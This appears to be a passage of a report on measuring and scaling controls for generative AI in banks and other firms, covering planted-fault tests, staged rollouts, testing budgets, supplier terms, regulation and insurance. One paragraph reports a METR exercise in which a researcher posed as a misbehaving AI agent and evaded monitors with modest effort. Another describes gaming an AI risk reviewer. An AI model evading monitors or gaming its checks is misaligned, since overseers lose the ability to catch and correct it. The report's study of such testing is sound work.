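Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims about these risks that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret. This seems right for the risk that people lose control of advanced models. It applies less to the retailer's assistant, because staff can count invented return rules and ask customers what they lost because of them.

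### Studies that could measure the effect

A firm can correct its incident count for undetected incidents by planting fake ones. Suppose somebody outside the monitoring team hides 50 fake incidents in each firm's records. If firm A's staff find 40 of them, they probably detect about 80% of real incidents too, so the firm's count of 16 is divided by 0.8 to give an estimate of 20. If firm B's staff find 10, its count of 8 is divided by 0.2 to give an estimate of 40.

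These estimates are rough because each firm planted only 50 faults. Firm A's detection rate could plausibly be from 66% to 90%, and firm B's from 10% to 34%. That puts firm A's total incidents between about 18 and 24, and firm B's between about 24 and 80. The estimates also depend on the planted faults resembling real ones. If the planted faults are easier to spot, both firms will overestimate their detection rates and underestimate their incidents.

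Planted tests can include people who try to avoid detection. For several weeks, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI agent (METR, 2026). The exercise found that modest effort was enough to evade the existing monitors, but that they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

Planted faults only measure detection. To find out whether a control reduces harm, a firm could introduce it in stages. Suppose the bank has 12 customer-service assistants and wants to know whether a second model that checks every promise about money is worth its cost. Each month, it adds the checker to three assistants chosen by lot. Until the last group gets the checker, the bank can compare the assistants that have it with those that don't.

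Suppose false promises fall from 20 to 12 per 10,000 conversations in the first group to get the checker, and from 20 to 17 in the groups still waiting for it. Something else, perhaps an update from the supplier, reduced false promises by three in every group, so the checker's effect is about five. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would give eight.

Drawing lots matters because managers would otherwise tend to give the checker to the worst assistants first, and those may have had an unusually bad month and would have improved anyway. The bank also has to measure both groups the same way, for example by having auditors read a random sample of conversations from every assistant. If it relied on the checker's own alerts, the assistants with the checker would appear to have more failures.

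Serious harm is rare, so studying it requires a lot of data. The bank would need to examine about 47,000 conversations with the checker and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false promises from 10 to 5 per 10,000 conversations. If only one false promise in ten costs a customer money, a study of those losses would need about ten times as many conversations. It would need even more if failures cluster in a few assistants. The bank could use refunds and complaints to measure losses without reading every conversation, but it would miss customers who never contacted it.

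A staged introduction also raises an ethical question, since some customers have to wait for the protection. The wait is easy to defend when the bank can't install the checker everywhere at once and doesn't know whether it works. It would be wrong to delay a control that good evidence already supports, or to leave a known route to serious harm open for the sake of a study.

Studies across several firms could measure harms that are too rare for one bank to measure alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using a single assessor removes some of the differences that arise when each company grades itself. If METR repeated the exercise with the same planted faults at each company, it could also compare how often each company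 detected them.

Researchers could also compare companies that adopt a control at different times. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick advises companies to require independent assessments when they buy AI. If some companies start doing this next year and others two years later, researchers could check whether losses fell first at the early adopters. This would be weaker evidence than random assignment because the early adopters may be more careful in other ways.

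Banking seems the easiest place to begin because large US banks already report their losses. Regulators could ask them to mark the losses that involved generative AI and record which controls were in place. American Banker reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, left generative AI out of its revised guidance on models in April because the technology is new and changing fast. Banks are therefore likely to choose different controls and introduce them at different times. This makes supervision harder but would let researchers compare the banks.

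## Conditions for extending controls across a firm

So far the bank has managed one refund assistant, or at most a dozen assistants. A large firm may use generative AI in hundreds of ways, from summarising contracts to paying suppliers, and it can't give each one a month of red teaming. It has to find out which systems it has, decide which need the most work, and keep enough people free to fix the problems found in testing.

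Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research interviewed 48 leaders at 28 organisations and concluded that creating separate controls for every application is unsustainable, according to MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails*. They advise firms to concentrate on technical architecture, innovation, staff and suppliers. Interviews can't show that this approach reduces harm, but the total cost of separate controls does rise with each application a firm adds.

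### A testing budget for 200 systems

The figures in this budget are invented.

| Risk | Systems | Tests of each system per year | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | Two 30-day tests | 600 |
| Medium | 40 | Two 5-day tests | 400 |
| Low | 150 | One half-day check | 75 |
| Total | 200 | | 1,075 |

If each tester works 215 days a year, the bank needs five. Giving every system two 30-day tests would take 12,000 person-days, or about 56 testers.

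The saving depends on putting each system in the right risk group. A dangerous system that the bank wrongly labels low-risk gets half a day of testing instead of 60 days. But moving ten systems from medium to high adds 500 person-days, more than a year's work for two people, so a manager with a fixed budget has a reason to resist. The person who sets the risk levels should therefore not be the person who pays for the tests.

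The budget also leaves no time for illness, new systems, retests or repairs. It covers only testing, but some systems need people to check their work every day. If the ten high-risk systems each make 1,000 decisions a day, and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the bank needs about 21 reviewers working eight-hour days.

### Finding every system

Every other control depends on the inventory. COSO gives a sample entry for a tool that reads invoices, listing its owner, purpose, data sources, model, location and importance. The entry for the refund assistant should also state that the assistant may explain fees but not grant refunds, and who can switch it off.

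The bank can estimate how many systems are missing by comparing two lists, as it could with two red teams' findings. If a network scan finds 150 systems, invoices and expense claims reveal 80, and 60 appear on both lists, the total is probably about 200 (150 × 80 / 60). The two lists together contain 170 systems, so about 30 are missing from both. The real number may be higher, because neither list would include a free chatbot on an employee's own phone. A supplier can also add AI to the bank's existing software without sending a new invoice.

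Staff are more likely to give up unapproved tools if they have a good approved one. In *Why AI risk management starts with a written policy* (Rosanes, 2026), Tim Davis, an executive at an insurance and risk management firm, recommends a written list of acceptable and forbidden tools, a company account with an AI service, and encouragement for staff to tell the IT department about mistakes. This encouragement will work only if staff can report a mistake without being punished for having used the tool.

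### Sorting by consequences

In November, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI. The OCC suggests that banks classify a system by what could happen if it failed, how much it can do by itself and how closely people oversee it, more than by how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

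*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists other factors, including whether the bank can reverse a mistake and how sensitive the data is. By these standards, an agent that pays suppliers would be high-risk. The refund assistant might be medium-risk, because staff can correct a false promise, and a tool for drafting internal emails would be low-risk. Managers should reclassify and retest the refund assistant before letting it grant refunds.

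State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

Low-risk systems can cause many of a firm's incidents because there are many of them. If each of the 150 low-risk systems has a 2% chance of a serious incident in a year, the bank should expect three a year. If each of the ten high-risk systems has a 20% chance, it should expect two, though those would probably cost more. The low-risk systems therefore need some basic protection, such as access limits and logging, even if they get little testing.

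Someone independent should also recheck a random sample of the low-risk labels. If the bank rechecks 15 of the 150 labels and finds no mistakes, as many as 25 could still be wrong (the 95% upper bound). A sample this small can reveal widespread mislabelling but can't rule out an isolated but dangerous mistake.

### Enough reviewers and reliable automation

A team of five testers may be large enough but still lack the right skills. Testing a lending system requires someone who understands credit, and testing an assistant that answers in Spanish requires a fluent speaker. A small team also depends heavily on each member.

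*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates audits of models as the most expensive kind of audit at AI developers and the quickest to go out of date, because they need scarce specialists and methods of attack keep changing. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and monitoring, stay valid for longer, and auditors with ordinary IT experience can do much of the work. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, but the bank could reasonably save its AI specialists for the ten high-risk systems and have IT auditors check the controls that many systems share.

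The bank can also reduce the work of daily review by choosing where people have to approve each decision. Morrison Foerster distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" review, in which a person approves an output before anyone uses it, from "human-on-the-loop" review, in which a person watches the system and can intervene. The second takes fewer people but only works if the person can notice a problem and stop it in time. An agent that can send 500 payments in a minute could do a lot of damage before anyone reacted.

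Automated tests save labour too, but their false alarms increase with the number of systems. Suppose software sends each of the 200 systems 100 questions a week, and its scorer wrongly flags 3% of good replies. Staff will receive about 600 false alarms a week, which will take 20 hours to check at two minutes each. Tired reviewers may switch off alerts or approve everything. COSO recommends that any rule for suppressing alerts expire, and that two people approve changes to what the software detects.

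Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, run in 2025 by the AI Verify Foundation and a government agency, paired 17 organisations that deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The organisers concluded that context should decide which risks to test, that suitable test data is seldom available in advance, and that testers may need to look inside an application as well as at its answers. They also advised caution when using models to score test results. Dealing with all of this takes time from people who know the business, so a bank can't expect to buy one standard test and run it on 200 systems. The pilot provides evidence about how firms can test, but not about how much harm the tests prevented.

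### Retesting after changes

Model updates can quickly use up a testing budget. Suppose 80 of the bank's systems run on the same supplier's model, of which four are high-risk, 16 medium-risk and 60 low-risk. Repeating one full test or check of each system after an update would take 230 person-days. With three updates a year, the bank would need 690 person-days, or more than three extra testers.

A firm would save money by rerunning saved regression tests automatically and doing a full test only where the results change or the consequences are serious. In an example from COSO, a supply-chain team compares new demand forecasts with recent sales after a supplier updates its model. The team then adjusts the thresholds for exceptions and retrains its planners if necessary.

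The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Supplier's model | Every system that uses it, starting with the high-risk ones |
| One system's instructions | That system, including answers that seem unrelated to the change |
| A shared document, such as the fee schedule | Every system that reads it |
| A new tool or permission | The system's risk level, then everything it can now do |

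The inventory needs to record which systems share a model or document. Otherwise, the bank might correct a fee in one assistant while five others keep quoting the old one.

### Information from suppliers

The bank can retest after an update only if it knows the update happened. A good contract would require the supplier to identify each model version, give notice of changes, keep the old version available during testing and report serious incidents. It would also give the bank a way to report false answers, which many suppliers' public reporting schemes exclude.

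Small firms may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. They can still choose a fixed model version where one is available and test the system every day with a few important questions to detect unannounced changes. If a firm can't get the information it needs for a high-risk use, it may have to choose another supplier or restrict what the system can do.

A supplier's certificates may cover less than the buyer needs to know. Gomez and colleagues found that AI developers commissioned outside tests of particular model capabilities and obtained security certificates, but they saw little evidence that outside assurance covered the governance of the whole company. Anthropic and OpenAI have since allowed embedded assessors, but these assessors examine selected risks at the developer and don't test, for example, whether a bank's assistant describes the bank's fees correctly.

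Relying on one supplier also means that a single fault can affect many systems at once. If the shared model starts inventing refund rules, the bank could have 80 incidents on the same afternoon and depend on one supplier to fix them all. It might need a second model for its most important services, though it would then have to test both.

### Lawful access to usage records

The bank needs records of real conversations to investigate incidents, find affected customers and make its tests realistic. Those conversations may contain account numbers, health details or complaints about named employees, so the bank can't let every tester read them.

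Morrison Foerster's summary of privacy questions covers permitted uses, consent, retention, deletion, suppliers' use of the data and transfers between countries. It suggests considering these questions separately for each use of AI, and again when the model, supplier, data or purpose changes. For example, a customer who agreed to let staff read a chat to resolve a complaint may not have agreed to let a supplier train a model on it.

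Deleting records quickly protects privacy but can make failures impossible to trace. If the bank keeps conversations for 60 days and a customer complains about a false promise after 90 days, staff can't check what the assistant wrote. The bank could keep a small set of records for longer with identifying details removed, give only a few investigators access to the originals, and log each time they use it. It should ask a lawyer to approve the arrangement before launch, so that investigators don't find out during an incident that nobody is allowed to read the records.

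Consent can also bias the tests. If only 40% of customers let the bank reuse their conversations, and those customers tend to ask simpler questions, replaying their chats will make the assistant look more reliable than it is.

### Reusing controls across similar systems

A firm can reuse some controls instead of designing every one from scratch. COSO sorts uses of generative AI into eight types according to what the system does, regardless of the product it runs on. The failures and most of the remedies in the table are COSO's examples, and similar systems could share the remedies.

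| Type of capability | Example of a failure | Control that similar systems could share |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | A tool read a new wording in a contract as "no discount" | Flag unfamiliar document templates for a person to check |
| Transforming and combining data | A delivery firm changed its data format, and fuel surcharges vanished from cost reports | Compare expected and received fields every night |
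| Processing and reconciling transactions | A wrong currency setting delayed the month-end accounts by two days | Check exchange rates every morning |
| Running workflows | Incorrect labels sent audit work to a junior employee | Check the recipient again before sending high-risk work |
| Forecasting and judgement | A cash forecast used outdated payment terms | Take terms only from a current, approved source |
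| Monitoring | A system missed duplicate suppliers because of a currency format | Convert records to a common format first |
| Finding and summarising information | A data feed stopped updating, so summaries left out a competitor's new product | Check that each source is up to date |
| Working with people through chat | A draft letter to shareholders included unpublished forecasts | Block unpublished figures until the responsible team approves them |

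Suppose the bank has 50 systems that answer questions from documents, and it takes 20 days to design a check for outdated sources and one day to connect it to each system. Designing the check once and connecting it to all 50 systems takes 70 days, whereas designing a separate check for each system would take 1,000 days. COSO says its templates can cut implementation from months to weeks, but it gives no measurements to support this.

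Shared technical platforms make controls easier to reuse. MIT Sloan describes an emerging approach with three connected platforms. One controls access to data, another gives staff a central place to deploy, test and monitor models, and the third logs what AI agents do, limits their access and refers some decisions to people. Business units can then start new projects with the controls already in place.

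Sharing a control also means that one failure can affect every system that uses it. If the check for outdated sources breaks, all 50 systems may quote old documents. The bank should therefore treat the check as high-risk, even if most of the systems that use it are low-risk.

Shared controls also can't replace tests of each use. The check for outdated sources would confirm that the retailer's assistant had the latest returns policy, but wouldn't reveal that the policy doesn't cover gifts. Many systems also belong to more than one type and need controls for each. COSO describes an assistant that drafted emails to customers and sometimes included confidential product plans. The firm needed rules for working with people through chat, human review of drafts before they were sent, and monitoring to detect sensitive text.

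### When findings arrive faster than repairs

A bigger testing team can make the backlog of repairs longer. Suppose the bank's tests find 40 faults a month, and each takes an engineer three days to repair and verify. Five engineers can repair about 30 a month, so the backlog grows by about ten a month and reaches about 120 after a year. If the engineers repair faults in the order they arrive, a fault found at that point waits about four months.

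If the bank hires more testers and finds 50 faults a month, the backlog will reach 240 after a year and the wait for repair will be eight months. The extra testing still has some value, because the bank can pick the worst faults to repair from a longer list. But if urgent work always comes first, minor faults may never get repaired, and some of them may affect thousands of customers.

To keep up with 40 faults a month, the bank would need seven engineers, two more than the five testers in the original budget. A board that approves only the testing budget has therefore paid for less than half of the work. The engineers also need some spare time, since one supplier update can produce a month's findings in a day.

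Fixing causes that several findings share is often cheaper than hiring more engineers. If the 40 monthly findings come from only 20 causes, and each takes three days to fix, the work takes 60 engineer-days a month, and the five engineers have about 90. Someone has to compare findings across products to group them correctly, which won't happen if each team keeps its own list.

In the meantime, the bank can block the affected questions or send them to staff. It should record these faults as contained rather than closed, or its backlog will look shorter than it is. It could also forbid new launches while any serious repair is overdue. This would give managers a reason to lend engineers to the repair team, though they might press testers to rate fewer faults as serious.

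### Should AI do most risk reviews?

AI reviewers could make it practical to check every system and every change. They can read a product description in seconds, apply the same questions each time and run at weekends. COSO supports using AI to help govern AI. The OCC used AI to help prepare its framework for examiners, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the framework.

In May 2025, NPR reported on internal Meta documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Product teams would complete a questionnaire about a proposed change and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new and complex issues. Former employees worried that faster launches with less scrutiny would allow more harm.

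A figure such as 90% doesn't show how much risk or work a company has handed to AI. In the bank's budget, 75% of the systems are low-risk, but they take only 7% of the testers' time. Automating all of those reviews would save 75 days a year. To save much more, the bank would have to automate the medium-risk and high-risk reviews, where mistakes do the most harm. Automating all the low-risk reviews is therefore easier to defend than it sounds, though it may save less time than its supporters expect.

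The main danger is that an AI reviewer depends on what the product team tells it. A team that wants to launch may learn which answers lead to approval, much as an automated attacker learns to exploit its scorer. A human reviewer could also be misled, but is more likely to know that the team's earlier changes caused complaints even though it called them minor. The AI reviewer's errors also repeat across the firm. If it fails to detect that a change in wording could alter a customer's legal rights, it will approve that kind of change every time.

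Before relying on an AI reviewer, the bank could give it and several experienced employees the same 100 past proposals, including 20 that later caused harm, and compare how many of the 20 each would have sent for a full review. If the AI reviewer caught 18 and the employees caught 14, keeping the employees in charge of those reviews would be hard to justify on safety grounds. The bank should use cases that never became public, because the model's training data may include well-publicised failures.

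If the results are good, the AI reviewer could screen everything and raise a system's risk level by itself, while only a person could lower the level or approve a high-risk launch. People should also review a random sample of the cases the AI rated low-risk. This would keep most of the speed of AI review and limit the damage from the most dangerous error, which is missing a serious risk.

### Binding duties and voluntary frameworks

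A few outside rules force firms to have some controls, but most of the detailed guidance is voluntary. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Rule or framework | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: transparency | Firms that provide or use certain AI systems | Binding; most duties began on 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Firms that provide or use them | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
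| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Model developers that sign it | Voluntary to sign |
| US guidance on banks' models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Not enforceable, and excludes generative AI |
| OCC framework on AI | Examiners of national banks | Creates no new duties for banks |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | Voluntary, with optional certification |

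The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, set the dates for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the earlier date applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and the later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bank's system for deciding who gets a personal loan would probably count as high-risk, while an assistant that explains fees probably would not. White & Case does not expect the delay to reduce firms' work much.

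Firms must already meet most of the Act's transparency rules, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. Older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rule on marking their output. The July amendment also weakened the duty to train staff. Firms now have to take measures to support AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

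The code of practice matters mainly to the bank's suppliers. According to Gomez and colleagues, developers that sign it must make somebody responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose whether to use internal auditors. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Neither the code nor these duties make a developer responsible for checking every customer's use.

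US guidance gives banks more discretion. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011 but does not cover generative or agentic AI. It also states that supervisors will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it. But Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that the excluded tools remain subject to general expectations for risk management and governance. KPMG adds that supervisors can still criticise poor risk management linked to unsafe practices or violations of law.

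The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap because it mainly concerns generative and agentic AI. Its 16 components cover subjects such as suppliers, testing and internal audit. Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards, but a sensible bank will expect examiners to ask about the components. The framework may therefore influence banks almost as much as a rule would, at least where examiners use it.

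The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises its AI risk framework around governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and outside auditors can certify compliance. Both can help a firm decide where to start, and a customer can make either one binding on a supplier by requiring it in a contract. But a certificate only shows that the supplier has a management system. A bank that uses the supplier's model still has to check whether it gives correct answers about the bank's fees.

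### What insurers do

Insurers could reward good controls by charging careful firms less, but at present there is clearer evidence that they are avoiding the risk. Rosanes reports that insurers are excluding generative AI from standard policies, sometimes by quietly adding an exclusion at renewal. AI mistakes have also led to claims against company directors and officers.

Firms may not be well prepared to extend controls. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher in which fewer than half of organisations had a formal framework for managing AI risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% (nearly elevenfold) between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies leave large gaps. However, few people used generative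 AI in 2021, so the starting number was probably small, and a lawsuit doesn't always lead to a payment. Gallagher also has a financial interest in these findings because it earns money from arranging insurance.

An insurance exclusion treats careful and careless firms alike. It may encourage a firm to improve its controls, because the firm must pay for its own losses, but it doesn't show which controls work. Some specialist insurers assess an AI system before they agree to cover its errors. If they charged less for systems with good test results, and later published the claims, they could reward controls and help show which ones reduce losses. There is little public evidence of such discounts.

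The bank should ask its insurer before renewal whether the policy would cover refunds that an assistant promised by mistake, and get the answer in writing. If the policy excludes them, the bank can compare the cost of separate cover with the cost of hiring another engineer to clear the repair backlog.
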